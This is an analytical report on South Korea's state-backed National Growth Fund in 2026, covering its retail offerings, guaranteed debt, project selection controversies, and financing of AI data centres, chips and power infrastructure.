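Sales opened on 30 September, and by 10 a.m. the major banks had sold only about 10% of their units. By the end of the day, savers had bought 35.7% of the total (김, 2026, *2차 국민참여성장펀드 첫날 2000억원 판매*), and about 230 billion won of the units for lower-income savers remained unsold.

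| | First offering | Second offering |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 22 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Target (billion won) | 600 | 600 |
| Reserved for lower-income savers (billion won) | 120 | 300 |
| Sold on the first day | About 87% | 35.7% |
| Final sales (billion won) | 600 | 519.8 |
| Time on sale | Five business days | Ten business days |

The second offering closed on 15 October at 86.6% of its target, 80.2 billion won short (안, 2026, *2차 국민참여성장펀드 완판 실패...목표액 86.6% 판매 그쳐*). Banks and regulators had expected it to sell out eventually. Securities firms sold 334.5 billion won and banks 170.3 billion. Lower-income savers bought 26.5% of the units, or about 138 billion won, less than half of what the FSC had set aside for them.

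The main reason was probably the stock market. The Kosdaq, an index of mostly smaller and technology companies, which are among the fund's main targets, fell 31% between 22 May and 14 September. The first funds did much better, falling at most 3.9% below their starting value and recovering to about 0.5% above it by the eve of the second offering. *State-backed AI fund draws cooler demand in second offering amid loss concerns* (Jun, 2026) reported that banks and securities firms held back from promoting the new units because earlier buyers had seen losses.

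A 3.9% fall is well within the state's first-loss layer, so it is odd that the value of savers' units fell. The most likely explanation is that the protection applies only when the fund pays out and is not included in the daily price. If so, savers who checked their balance over the summer would have seen a loss despite the state's promise to absorb it.

The rules on who could buy also slowed sales. Excluding people who bought in May removed some of the keenest customers. The quota for lower-income savers limited sales to other buyers in the first week, but it cannot explain the final shortfall, because anyone eligible could buy the leftover units in the second week. 박 (2026), in *넉 달 만에 뒤바뀐 흥행 성적표···국민성장펀드 2차 고전한 이유*, attributed the weak result to low returns and the long wait for investors to get their money back, and reported doubts that tax relief and state support were enough to attract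 investors.

The tax relief was also poorly suited to the people the FSC most wanted to reach. A deduction of 1 million won saves 350,000 won for someone whose top tax rate is 35%, but only 60,000 won for someone whose top rate is 6%. People on modest wages are also less able to lock money away for five years.

The two offerings together raised about 1.12 trillion won. That is useful to small technology companies but is only 1.5% of the 75 trillion won that private investors were to supply over five years, so the shortfall does little harm to the fund's finances.

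### Debt outside the official figures

The guarantee lets the government support industry on a large scale with little effect on its headline debt. Critics call such obligations "shadow debt". State-guaranteed debt and the debts of public institutions will together reach 1,155 trillion won in four years, according to *국가보증·공공기관 부채 눈덩이…'그림자 부채' 4년뒤 1천155조* (안, 2026). Guaranteed debt alone is to grow by more than 30 trillion won a year, partly because of the National Growth Fund and partly because of new bonds to finance investment in the United States. Public institutions, led by the state housing company, will contribute more to the overall increase than the fund, adding 219 trillion won of debt over the same four years.

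The official national debt was due to fall to 48.0% of GDP under the 2027 budget. In *채무비율 낮아져도 빚 부담은 눈덩이…호황기 추가 세수 어디에 쓰나*, 김 (2026) reported criticism that guaranteed debt, public institutions' debt and interest costs were growing quickly even as that ratio improved.

The government expects the national debt to reach 1,700 trillion won, or 49% of GDP, in 2030, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *Fiscal spending to top 1,000 trillion won by 2030* (2026). Those figures imply a GDP of about 3,470 trillion won. If all 75 trillion won of the fund's guaranteed bonds were outstanding that year, counting them as national debt would raise the ratio by about two percentage points.

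Even that overstates the likely cost, because the fund will own the loans and shares it buys. If it lost a tenth of the 75 trillion won, the state would lose 7.5 trillion, about 0.2% of GDP, which South Korea can afford. The stronger form of the objection is about openness. A government that gave companies 7.5 trillion won in grants would have to put them in the budget and defend them, whereas losses on guaranteed bonds can take years to appear.

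The fund's losses could also come when the government is least able to cover them. The government's debt forecast depends on the semiconductor boom continuing, and the fund has invested heavily in chips and in the data centres that use them. A slump in demand for AI hardware would reduce tax revenue just as the fund's borrowers ran into trouble, so the state would have to honour its guarantees with less money.

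### Pressure on bond yields

Investors who buy the KDB's guaranteed bonds could have bought treasury or company bonds instead. When the KDB sells more, it may have to offer a higher yield, and other borrowers may then have to do the same. Companies outside the fund would then bear part of the programme's cost by paying more to borrow, even though the programme is meant to make investment cheaper.

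In 2027 the effect should be modest. The government used extra tax revenue to widen its planned cut in net treasury bond issuance to 17.5 trillion won, 5 trillion more than it first proposed, according to 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산] 국채 발행 17.5조 줄인다지만…세수 호황에도 늘어나는 나랏빚*. The KDB would add at most about 15 trillion won to the bond supply, not counting bonds that only replace older ones. That would offset most of the cut, but some of the KDB's borrowing is not new, because it was already selling guaranteed bonds in 2026. The bonds for investment in the United States will also add to the supply.

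The 18 trillion won is a maximum, so the KDB has some freedom to delay bond sales when the market is weak. That freedom is limited because companies will expect the money once the committee has approved their projects. Raising the money would be harder in a year without a chip boom, since the treasury might have to borrow more while the fund's bond sales were still growing.

### Public losses and private gains

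The first-loss layer is open to the objection that taxpayers cover losses while investors profit from gains. The FSC responds that the layer draws in private investors and that ordinary people can share in the profits by buying the public funds.

The second half of this argument is rather weak. Savers have put in 1.12 trillion won, so most of the gains on the private side will go to banks, pension funds and companies. (Pension funds do pay ordinary people in the end, though this would be true of any successful investment they made.)

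The first half depends on whether investors need so much protection. Privately managed pools raised nearly twice their goal in 2026, which suggests that the state could have offered some institutions less protection and still raised enough money. The FSC could test this by letting managers compete on how little first-loss money they need. Savers were harder to attract. In the autumn, 80 billion won of units went unsold despite a tax deduction and a first-loss layer worth 20% of savers' money.

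### The risk to savers

The state's stake protects savers from an ordinary downturn but not from a crash. If the whole pool fell as far as the Kosdaq did between May and September, the state would lose its entire stake and savers would lose about 17% of their money, before tax relief. Savers would not be able to cash out early.

The FSC and the banks answer that a few months is too short to judge investments that need years to pay off, and Kwon called the fund "a meaningful opportunity" to share in the growth of future industries. They are right about the time horizon, but five years gives prices time to recover without guaranteeing that they will, and a saver who loses a job in the second year cannot sell. The units are reasonable for people who can spare the money. Reserving half of an offering for those with the lowest incomes is harder to defend, because they are the most likely to need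 their savings back before five years are up.

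## How projects are chosen

Two committees must approve a project before the public half of the fund can pay for it. The investment deliberation committee reviews it first, and the fund management deliberation committee then makes the final decision. The government has considerable influence over which projects reach that stage.

### From proposal to approval

Companies, local governments and ministries can all propose projects, and by the fund's launch they had requested slightly more than its total. The Asia Business Daily's *Park Sangjin, KDB Chairman* reported that in January 2026 the bank's chairman was willing to approve more than the 30 trillion won planned for the year if industry needed it.

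Financial companies look for projects too. The KDB planned to work with financial groups, securities firms and insurers in a partnership provisionally named the National Growth Fund Alliance, according to The Asia Business Daily (2025). The KDB's secretariat handles administration and supports the committees. Its staff include private-sector experts, and financial groups were to lend it more than ten specialists.

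The investment committee works through subcommittees for different industries. Private financial institutions, industry experts and KDB employees take part. The fund management committee then makes the final decision on whether to use the High-Tech Strategic Industry Fund's money. Its membership is less clear. Members with an interest in a project must recuse themselves from its review.

A third body, the strategy committee, advises on the fund's direction and how to divide its money, but has no say over individual projects. Lee Eog-weon co-chairs it with Seo Jung-jin of the biotechnology company Celltrion and Park Hyeon-joo of the financial group Mirae Asset. The other members are five vice ministers, ten people from finance and industry, and two who represent the regions and young people.

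The FSC says the committee gathers opinions from different sectors. Keeping it away from individual deals also makes sense because some of its members run businesses that could gain from them. Mirae Asset's securities arm, for example, is a lead underwriter for the planned stock market listing of Upstage, one of the AI companies the fund has invested in. This does not show that anyone acted improperly. But general advice can also benefit a company. In April 2026, for example, the committee discussed the second batch of megaprojects, which included biotechnology.

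The FSC does not appear to have published a scoring system showing how the committees weigh a company's technology against its finances or location. Kim Sang-bong, an economist at Hansung University, called for tighter standards around the time of the launch. In *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund*, Kim warned that financially weak small companies might use cheap loans meant for growth to refinance old debt.

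The FSC also will not punish financial firms for investments and loans they make as part of the programme unless they act intentionally or with gross negligence, as Financial News' *Liability Exemptions Granted to Financial Firms* (2026) reported in March. This makes some sense, because a banker who fears punishment for every failed loan will lend only to safe borrowers. The firms can still lose their own money, but where the state carries much of the risk, they now have less reason to avoid ordinary carelessness.

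### How the government names megaprojects

A meeting of ministers, chaired by the deputy prime minister, coordinates the ministries' work on the fund. In November 2025 the government decided that the ministers would choose the first company to receive public money, a decision the fund management committee would normally make, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Investment Recipient of Advanced Strategic Industry Fund to Be Decided*. The government cited national strategy as the reason for the exception.

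Since then, the fund has been steered mainly by naming megaprojects. The first batch was worth about 11 trillion won and focused on semiconductors. Its best-known AI project is "K-Nvidia", which aims to build Korean rivals to Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. Lee, the science minister and the KDB's chairman met five Korean AI chip companies in March 2026 to promote it. By then or soon after, one of them, Rebellions, had secured 640 billion won, including 250 billion from the public half of the fund.

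The second batch of projects, announced in April, was worth about 10 trillion won. It included sovereign AI, AI data centres linked to renewable energy, and an industrial zone for AI, robotics, hydrogen and energy at Saemangeum, where Hyundai's AI Factory is located. The FSC said it picked these projects for their effect on high-tech industries and regional economies.

Naming a megaproject can come close to choosing a company, though it does not formally do so. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that the FSC expected the second batch to support three or four biotechnology companies, two in renewable energy and one in unmanned aircraft. If officials expect only one recipient in a field with few large companies, they probably have a fair idea which company it will be. In November the committee approved a loan of 1.1 trillion won to Korean Air, partly to expand its drone factory in Busan.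 It is unclear whether this was the project officials had in mind.

The fund's choice of AI start-ups also reflects the government's priorities. 유 (2026) pointed out in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* that Upstage, Rebellions and FuriosaAI all make AI models or chips, and that none mainly provides services such as chatbots. This fits a policy of building the country's own AI technology, whether or not these companies offer the best returns.

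The two batches total 21 trillion won, or 14% of the fund's original size, so the committees have a lot of money left for projects the government has not named.

### The 40% target for the regions

The fund aims to place at least 40% of its investments outside greater Seoul, a modest target given that about half of all South Koreans live in those regions. It had met the target by the time of parliament's audit in October 2026, with 44.6% of the approved money going to those regions.

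The money was spread very unevenly among those regions. The approval figures below come from Song Eon-seog, a lawmaker in the opposition People Power Party, whom 박 (2026) quoted in *국민성장펀드 심사ㆍ특혜 의혹 도마*. The population shares are approximate.

| Region | Share of approved money | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Greater Seoul | 55.4% | 51% |
| Honam (south-west) | 28.7% | 10% |
| Yeongnam (south-east) | 7.9% | 24% |
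| Rest of the country | 8.0% | 15% |

Honam had received about nine times as much per resident as Yeongnam. Honam is the traditional stronghold of President Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party, while most of Yeongnam usually favours the People Power Party, which helps explain why Song objected. Song also alleged that the government had let an offshore wind project at Shinan, in Honam, skip the feasibility study that large public projects normally need.

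Honam may have done well simply because it has a great deal of land and renewable energy, which suit the data centres and power projects the government wants. A few very large projects can also change the regional shares a lot. Hyundai's 2.2 trillion won project at Saemangeum, also in Honam, came after the audit and will have raised the region's total further. Politics would still have played a part, but earlier, when the government named Saemangeum and renewable-powered data centres as priorities. After that, Honam was bound to do well even if the committees treated every application fairly.

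The target is also a poor measure of how much a region gains. Most of the money for Hyundai's project will buy GPUs, so much of it will go abroad, even though the project is in Honam. For smaller companies, the FSC plans a regional investment fund of at least 200 billion won a year, with 60% or more going to local businesses. But 200 billion won is only 0.5% of the 40 trillion won the programme aims to approve in 2027, so whether the programme meets the target will depend mostly on large projects.

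### Finding companies that banks overlook

In April 2026 the FSC acknowledged that the KDB and the five largest financial groups were finding most of the projects, and that they paid more attention to a company's finances and collateral than to its technology. The fund could therefore miss companies with good technology but poor short-term results. These are the companies that "productive finance" was meant to help.

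The government built the system around the KDB and the financial groups. Their staff find projects, work in the secretariat and take part in the first review. They know how to assess a borrower, but that skill is of limited use in judging whether a new chip will work.

The FSC responded with a consultative body called the Growth Company Discovery Council. Venture capital firms, private equity firms and ministries would use it to recommend companies they had already backed that needed a larger investment to grow. The FSC placed the council in the government office that promotes the fund. In May the KDB also agreed to share information with three regional financial groups, according to the FSC's *FSC Chairman attends private-public joint seminar on National Growth Fund* (2026). That may help the fund find companies outside Seoul, but it adds more banks to a system that already relied heavily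 on them.

It is unclear whether the council has met or recommended anyone. The best evidence of change is a small deal in November, when the fund management committee approved 95 billion won for NX3 Games, a game developer. This was the first time the programme had followed up an investment by the Fund of Funds, which puts state money into venture capital funds. 도 reported that the Fund of Funds is meant to find promising young companies, which the National Growth Fund then helps to expand.

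This is how the FSC wanted the new approach to work, although a game developer is not an obvious example of the technology companies it was worried about missing. It is also a single deal that made up 2% of the 4.3 trillion won the committee approved that day. The other 98% went to projects by Hyundai Motor, Korean Air, Doosan and HD Hyundai, all part of large business groups. Song complained at the October audit about how much of the fund's money was going to big companies.

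The fund has backed technology companies without strong finances, including Rebellions. But it invested in Rebellions before the April reform, when the company was already one of the best-known AI start-ups in the country. Deals like that show that the fund is willing to take risks, but not that it can find good companies that are little known.

### The October audit

On 8 October 2026, lawmakers questioned Lee about the fund during parliament's annual audit. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party accused the fund management committee of simply confirming decisions others had made. The committee had approved all 30 investment proposals put to it, as 박 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 투자심의 공정성 논란*.

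Thirty approvals in a row are hard to reconcile with a strict final review. If the committee rejected one proposal in ten on average, it would have only about a 4% chance of approving 30 in a row. But the secretariat or the investment committee may turn away weak proposals earlier, or companies may improve them before the final vote. The FSC could address this doubt by publishing how many proposals fail at each stage, which it does not appear to have done.

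Park also said that some committee members had direct interests in companies the fund was considering. These members had sat out the reviews but could still join their colleagues for lunch or dinner before or after the meeting. The complaint is reasonable, because recusal has limited value if a member can make the case for a company over dinner, and it would be easy to keep such members away from the meals too. Lee replied that the fund had procedures to prevent conflicts of interest and promised to take more care in managing the money.

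The most detailed case involved FuriosaAI. Park said the government had agreed to invest 370 billion won before private investors had committed all their money, which looked like special treatment. Lee answered that only a small part of the private money was missing. Some members of the investment committee had opposed the deal, but Lee said they did not speak for the whole committee. Song asked for documents showing how the fund had dealt with objections to FuriosaAI and Upstage.

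The order of the commitments proves little by itself, because the fund exists partly to give private investors the confidence to join. Lee's defence also weakens the case for the investment, because the more private money FuriosaAI had already secured, the harder it is to argue that the company needed the state's help, even if the suspicion of favouritism is weaker. The objections matter more because they show that at least some members did not treat the first review as a formality, but both companies still got the money. Without the documents Song requested, it is impossible to tell whether the fund answered the objections or just outvoted them.

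Park argued that the National Growth Fund could lose money, citing the older, state-backed New Deal Fund. Of the 17 parts of that fund that had reached the end of their terms, eight had lost a total of about 20.5 billion won, of which the state covered 13.9 billion. This is weak evidence about the National Growth Fund's choices, because investors in young companies expect many failures and the figures leave out what the other nine parts earned.

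### The Upstage dispute

The most specific accusation of political favouritism concerns Upstage. Ha Jung-woo, a former AI researcher at Naver, was President Lee's senior secretary for AI from June 2025 to April 2026. He had advised Upstage since 2021 and had received 10,000 shares as payment. In August 2025 the government chose Upstage as one of five developers for its sovereign AI model project, and the company later received money from the National Growth Fund.

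*Upstage IPO faces scrutiny after Han Dong-hoon's election victory* (Jun, 2026) gives the company's account of what happened to the shares. When Ha entered government, 4,444 shares that Ha did not yet fully own went back to Upstage's chief executive for 100 won each. The other 5,556 went into a blind trust, which an independent manager runs without telling the owner what it buys or sells. Han Dong-hoon made the issue central to a successful by-election campaign against Ha in June. A lawyer close to Han suspected that Ha might get the returned shares back after leaving office, but offered no direct evidence.

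The shares in the trust would be worth about 278 million won (roughly $184,000 at the June 2026 exchange rate) at an illustrative price of 50,000 won each, which is enough to create a real conflict of interest. A blind trust reduces that conflict, but Ha knew which shares had gone in and could not be sure the manager had sold them.

The opposition raised the matter again on 10 November, when Cho Bae-sook of the People Power Party warned parliament's budget committee that it could become a "second Daejang-dong", a reference to a property development scandal. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, replied that experts had chosen Upstage fairly and that Ha had no influence, as 이 (2026) reported in *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기*. But Ryu was talking about the AI model project, which the science ministry runs, so his answer does not establish how the National Growth Fund made its own decision.

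Cho also found it suspicious that Upstage had stayed in the model project while Naver, Ha's former employer, had dropped out. Naver's exit could just as easily support the government, because Naver would have been an obvious company to protect if Ha had been using the post to help old associates.

The strongest evidence for the government's choice of Upstage is that private investors supplied 430 billion of the 560 billion won the company raised, and the fund only 130 billion. Investors risking their own money presumably thought the company was worth it. But their judgement was not fully independent of the government's, since state backing can itself attract private money. An investment banker told Jun that Upstage's place in the state AI project was one of the main reasons for its valuation of over a trillion won.

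No public evidence shows that Ha or anyone else intervened in the fund's decision on Upstage. The government does openly steer the choice of industries and megaprojects. An elected government can legitimately do this, but it makes independent review of individual companies more important.

That review will come under more pressure in 2027, when the fund aims to approve 40 trillion won, because an annual target gives officials a reason to approve projects. 이데일리 reported on 30 November that more people were calling for the fund to settle its investment principles before it grows.

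## Loans and infrastructure finance for computing and power

After the committee approves a data centre or power project, the fund provides most of the money as low-interest loans or infrastructure finance. By the end of November 2026, it had approved 18.9 trillion won through these two channels, more than half of its total.

A loan goes to an existing company, which must repay it whatever happens to the project. Infrastructure finance usually goes to a new company that owns a single project and can repay only from what the project earns. This difference largely determines who loses money if a building is finished late, its processors sit idle or newer chips make them obsolete.

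### How a low-interest loan works

The loans grew out of an earlier KDB programme for chip makers. In 2024, when many people doubted whether Samsung and other Korean chip companies could keep up, the government had the bank offer 17 trillion won over three years at the lowest rates on the market. Some people wanted grants, but Kim Ki-tae, the FSC official who designed that programme and later worked on the fund, said in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that the budget was too tight for large ones. He said the loans proved even more effective because they cut companies' costs for relatively little public money.

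Low-interest loans cost less than grants. Lowering the interest rate on 17 trillion won by one percentage point costs 170 billion won a year, a hundredth of the cost of giving the same sum away. But a company that saves one percentage point of interest has much less reason to build a factory than one that gets the factory for free, so the lower cost does not show which method produces more investment.

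A company applies to borrow for a specific purpose, such as a server hall or a production line. If the committee approves, the public half of the fund lends at an interest rate close to its own borrowing cost. The KDB often adds a smaller loan from its own account. For very large sums, private banks can join in a syndicated loan, in which several lenders fund one loan on common terms.

The borrower carries nearly all of the project's risk. If its data centre opens a year late, the company still pays that year's interest while the building earns nothing. It also owes the full amount even if its processors stand idle or lose their value. The public lenders lose money only if the company as a whole cannot repay them.

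Because chips age quickly, the length of the loan matters too. Naver's loan runs for five years. Asia Business Daily reported that in May 2026 the fund approved a twelve-year loan for a battery materials factory and a ten-year loan of 20 billion won for Keunwoo, which makes power distribution panels for AI data centres. The shorter term is sensible for processors, because a company that borrowed for ten years to buy them could still be paying for them long after they had stopped being worth the electricity needed to run them.

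### The Naver loan

The committee approved the 400 billion won loan for Naver's Sejong data centre on 15 April 2026. Naver will use the loan to improve its language model, HyperCLOVA X, and to add AI to its search engine. According to The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Provides 400 Billion Won Low-Interest Loan for Naver*, the FSC wanted the loan to make Korean AI less dependent on large foreign technology companies.

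The loan covers 43% of the project's 922.1 billion won cost. The public half of the fund is lending 340 billion won of it and the KDB 60 billion. The lenders have a claim on one of the country's most profitable internet companies as well as on the servers.

The interest rate is "in the 3% range", which in Korean usage means from 3% to just under 4%. This is higher than the 2% level the FSC advertised when it presented the fund in September 2025. At that 3% range, Naver pays between 12 and 16 billion won a year in interest while it owes the full sum.

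How much Naver saves depends on what it would have paid elsewhere and how quickly it repays the loan.

| Discount on the market rate | Saving per year on the full sum (billion won) | Five-year saving if Naver repays at the end (billion won) | Five-year saving with equal yearly repayments (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 percentage point | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 percentage points | 8 | 40 | 24 |

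The rate a private lender would have offered Naver for the same five years does not appear to be public. In bond markets, companies with credit as strong as Naver's usually pay well under one percentage point more than the government does. If the fund lent at roughly the government's rate, Naver probably saves less than 4 billion won a year, and perhaps only about 2 billion. An actual quote from a bank could change this estimate.

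Even a full percentage point off the interest rate would save Naver at most 20 billion won over five years, or 2.2% of the project's cost. The exchange rate could matter more. The won's rise between March and December 2026 cut the won price of goods sold in dollars by about 11%. If Naver spends half its budget on imported processors, a change of that size would alter its costs by about 50 billion won.

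### How infrastructure finance works

In infrastructure finance, the businesses behind a project set up a project company and buy shares in it, sometimes alongside the fund. The company borrows the rest of the money it needs, then hires a builder, arranges a power supply, buys equipment and charges customers fees or rent. That income pays the running costs first, then the lenders, then the shareholders. If the income is too low to repay the loans, the lenders can normally claim only the project's assets, not those of its owners.

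Private lenders use the same structure. In November 2026 KB Kookmin Bank said it would arrange the loans for a 12.6 trillion won project led by Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. The project will buy GPUs and other equipment and supply computing to Naver's cloud business. *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (Park, 2026) describes the loan as the largest syndicated loan in South Korea's history and the first in the country to finance GPUs. Loans will cover about 10.7 trillion won, or 85% of the cost, and the lenders expect to be repaid from years of computing revenue. The project is larger than the total the fund plans to approve for AI in 2027.

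With so much debt, the contracts matter a lot. The project company loses money on idle processors unless a customer has promised to pay for a fixed amount of computing, whether or not it uses it.

| Problem | Who pays under a low-interest loan | Who pays in a project company |
|---|---|---|
| The building is late | The borrower | Shareholders, unless the builder has agreed to pay for delays |
| Processors stand idle | The borrower | The customer if it must pay regardless of use; otherwise shareholders, then lenders |
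| Chips lose their value early | The borrower | Shareholders, then lenders if income falls before the company has repaid them |

Banks can also take part by investing in funds that finance infrastructure. The FSC cut the risk weight on qualifying policy funds from 400% to 100%. A risk weight determines how much of its own capital a bank must hold against an investment. At the standard minimum of 8%, a bank that puts 100 billion won into such a fund now needs 8 billion won of capital instead of 32 billion. This will bring in more bank money, but it does not reduce the risk of investing in a data centre.

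### The National AI Computing Center

The best-known project of this kind is the National AI Computing Center, a data centre for 15,000 AI chips at Haenam, on the south-west coast. The government wants it to provide affordable computing for universities, research institutes and small companies, and a place to test Korean-made AI chips.

The project company, KOACC, was founded in June 2026. Its largest shareholder is Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, and its other partners include Naver Cloud, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and the telecoms company KT. Digital Today reported the sources of KOACC's 400 billion won in share capital.

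| Shareholder | Amount (billion won) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private consortium | 284 | 71% |
| National budget, through the KDB | 80 | 20% |
| Public half of the National Growth Fund | 18 | 4.5% |
| Infrastructure fund of the state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea | 18 | 4.5% |

The project costs about 2.4 trillion won, so KOACC still has to borrow around 2 trillion. The government's plan includes low-interest loans from public lenders, so the National Growth Fund could lend the center far more than it paid for its shares.

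KOACC broke ground on 3 August 2026 and aims to open the centre at the end of 2028. KOACC will offer some computing from a Samsung SDS data centre in 2027 but has not decided how much, according to *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026). The local government and the power company KEPCO have confirmed a 40-megawatt power supply.

#### What the government gave up to get it built

The government first planned to own 51% of the center, but nobody bid in either of the first two tenders. It then cut the public share to 29% and dropped a requirement that half of the chips be Korean by 2030, instead asking bidders to propose ways to promote Korean chips. The Samsung SDS consortium was the only bidder in the third tender.

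The old chip requirement would have been hard to meet. Of the 201 Korean AI chips the government allocated to users in 2025, only 26 had reached live service. A company that had to fill half a data centre with Korean chips by 2030 would have worried about finding customers.

The lower public stake also means less control. South Korean company law requires two thirds of the votes cast for major decisions, such as changing the articles of association. A 51% owner can block those decisions, but a 29% owner cannot if everyone votes. The shareholders' agreement may give the government extra rights, but its terms are secret.

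In October the science ministry refused to tell Kim Sun-min, a lawmaker in the small Rebuilding Korea Party, what discounts universities and start-ups would receive, how many directors the public side could nominate, or what would happen if KOACC missed its policy goals. ZDNet Korea, a technology news site, reported that the ministry cited confidentiality clauses and trade secrets. It also said that KOACC, because it was mostly private, was not subject to parliament's annual audit or to the state auditor.

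Some of this secrecy is normal, because a company negotiating chip prices should not have to publish its budget. Secrecy about the discounts is harder to justify, because they are the main public benefit the government promised in return for its money, and researchers will have to know them anyway to use the center. Kim asked for regular outside checks once the center opens, which seems fair given the 116 billion won of public capital.

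#### Idle capacity and ageing chips

The center's debts will make its finances sensitive to how many of its chips customers rent. Suppose KOACC borrows 2 trillion won at 4% and repays it in equal yearly payments. Over seven years, the payments would be about 333 billion won a year. The table shows how much each of the 15,000 chips would have to earn per rented hour just to cover the debt payments.

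| Share of hours rented | Won per hour, seven-year loan | Won per hour, five-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,500 | 3,400 |
| 70% | 3,600 | 4,900 |
| 50% | 5,100 | 6,800 |

Electricity and staff would be additional costs. If KOACC set its prices expecting customers to rent 70% of the hours and they rented only 50%, it would be short by about 95 billion won a year. A year's delay would cost up to 80 billion won in interest if the company had already drawn the whole loan.

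The government could fill some of the gap as a customer. It planned to consider the center first when public programmes need to rent GPUs, and a KOACC manager said at the groundbreaking that public demand would have priority. This makes failure less likely but moves the risk of idle capacity back to the taxpayer.

Low use of government-supported GPUs gives some reason to worry about demand. The science ministry rents GPUs from cloud companies and allocates them to businesses and other users. 남 and 한 (2026) reported in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 350 of the 478 GPUs the ministry allocated in 2026, or 73%, ran at less than half of their capacity, compared with 71% in 2025. The ministry replied that use rises and falls with the stage of a research project, and that it had allocated all the GPUs the government itself owned. It did not explain how it measured utilisation.

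These figures suggest that cheap access does not guarantee heavy use, though they do not show that the cloud companies lost money, since the government was paying them rent. One likely reason for the low use is a lack of skilled staff. In a 2023 survey of 2,354 Korean companies with AI businesses, respondents rated the shortage of AI workers 4.25 out of 5 as a difficulty and the shortage of computing 3.62. The survey is dated, and demand for computing has grown a great deal since, so it is better evidence about the shortage of people than about the supply of GPUs.

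KOACC has tried to limit the risk of ageing chips by delaying its choice of model. The original proposal used Nvidia's B200 as its standard, but 한 (2026), in *국가AI컴퓨팅센터 GPU, B200 확정 아냐…최신 AI 반도체 도입*, quoted a science ministry official who said the center would buy whatever suited it best at the time of purchase. Waiting is sensible because the B200 will be an old chip by the end of 2028. But newer chips tend to use more electricity. The planned 40 MW allows about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, so the center may have enough power for fewer than 15,000 chips of a more powerful model.

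Some claims about the center's future look too optimistic. 한 (2026), in *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 ‘AI 수도’ 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*, reported that it would grow to 80 MW and 50,000 GPUs by 2030. That would leave 1.6 kilowatts per GPU, but a server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, or 1.8 per GPU, before cooling. On the same day, the ministry official said nobody had decided on an expansion. The 50,000 figure may come from the government's target for the whole country, which includes the center's 15,000 GPUs. The same report estimated that construction would create 20,000 jobs, which seems implausible for a two-storey building when much of the budget will be spent on imported chips.

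### The Smilegate data centres

The fund took on more risk in a project by Smilegate, a computer game company building two data centres. On 28 May 2026 the committee approved 500 billion won, half in shares and half in subordinated loans. Subordinated lenders are repaid after ordinary lenders but before shareholders.

Suppose the data centres cost 1.5 trillion won, banks lend 1 trillion on ordinary terms, and the fund's 500 billion covers the rest. If the project lost a fifth of its value, or 300 billion won, the fund would lose all of the 250 billion it put into shares and 50 billion of its loans. If the project lost a third, the fund would lose its entire 500 billion before the banks lost anything. Smilegate presumably buys shares too, which would reduce the fund's losses, but the fund would still protect the banks.

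A subordinated loan could be a good use of public money if banks would otherwise refuse to lend. It is harder to justify for a data centre with reliable customers, which should be able to borrow without one. The FSC expects the project to improve Smilegate's ability to make AI content and to reduce dependence on foreign data centres, but those benefits are vague. The loan should also earn a higher interest rate than one like Naver's to make up for the extra risk, though the FSC does not appear to have published the rate.

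### Wind power and undersea cable

The fund also finances the power that data centres need. On 25 June 2026 the committee approved a total of 370 billion won for an onshore wind farm at Yeongyang, in the south-east, an undersea cable factory owned by LS Cable, and a factory that makes circuit boards for memory chips. 류 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, AI 전력망에 3700억 투입…에너지 인프라로 지원축 확장*, took this as a sign that officials thought it too narrow to focus on chips and data centres when electricity was becoming the bottleneck.

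The wind farm gets infrastructure finance, and the two factories get loans. If the cable loan is the 80 billion won that the FSC later presented as support for physical AI, the other two projects share 290 billion won.

A wind farm earns money by selling electricity, so its finances are quite different from a data centre's. Its turbines last for 20 years or more, and it has no chips to replace. Its main risks are construction delays, weak wind and a grid that cannot take its power.

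The Yeongyang wind farm is meant to supply data centres, according to 메트로신문's *국민성장펀드, AI 전력·반도체 공급망에 3700억원 지원* (2026). A data centre that draws 40 MW day and night needs about 350 gigawatt-hours a year. Onshore turbines typically average about a quarter of their maximum output, so generating that much would take about 160 MW of turbines, and the data centre would still need the grid on calm days.

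The cable factory could help more with the grid itself. Much of South Korea's renewable energy is in the south-west, while demand is concentrated around Seoul. Undersea lines can carry power north while crossing fewer towns and farms. But the loan pays for the factory, and somebody still has to plan, approve and lay the lines.

### Grid connections

The grid is the biggest physical obstacle to spending the 2027 money quickly. Developers of sites that will draw at least 10 MW must generally pass a grid-impact assessment, which examines whether the local network can handle the load. Data centres account for 93% of the capacity in applications for this assessment, as 최 (2026) reported in *“AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*.

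In November 2026 the government moved to raise the pass mark for data centres in the Seoul region from 70 to 75 points, while keeping it at 70 elsewhere, Edaily reported. The new mark will also apply to pending applications. Data-centre companies complained that it was unfair to single out one industry, according to the Electronic Times. They have a point about the pending applications, since those developers chose their sites under the old rules. Treating data centres differently is easier to defend because they make up almost all of the new demand.

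Large new data centres were already nearly impossible to build around Seoul. Developers responded by planning sites just below the 10 MW threshold for assessment, as 최 (2026) found in *대형 막히자 '9㎿'로 몰린다…수도권 '소형 AIDC' 급증*. This doesn't reduce the load on the grid, because five 9 MW sites use more power than one 40 MW site. Small sites are also a poor fit for training large models, which works best with thousands of processors close together.

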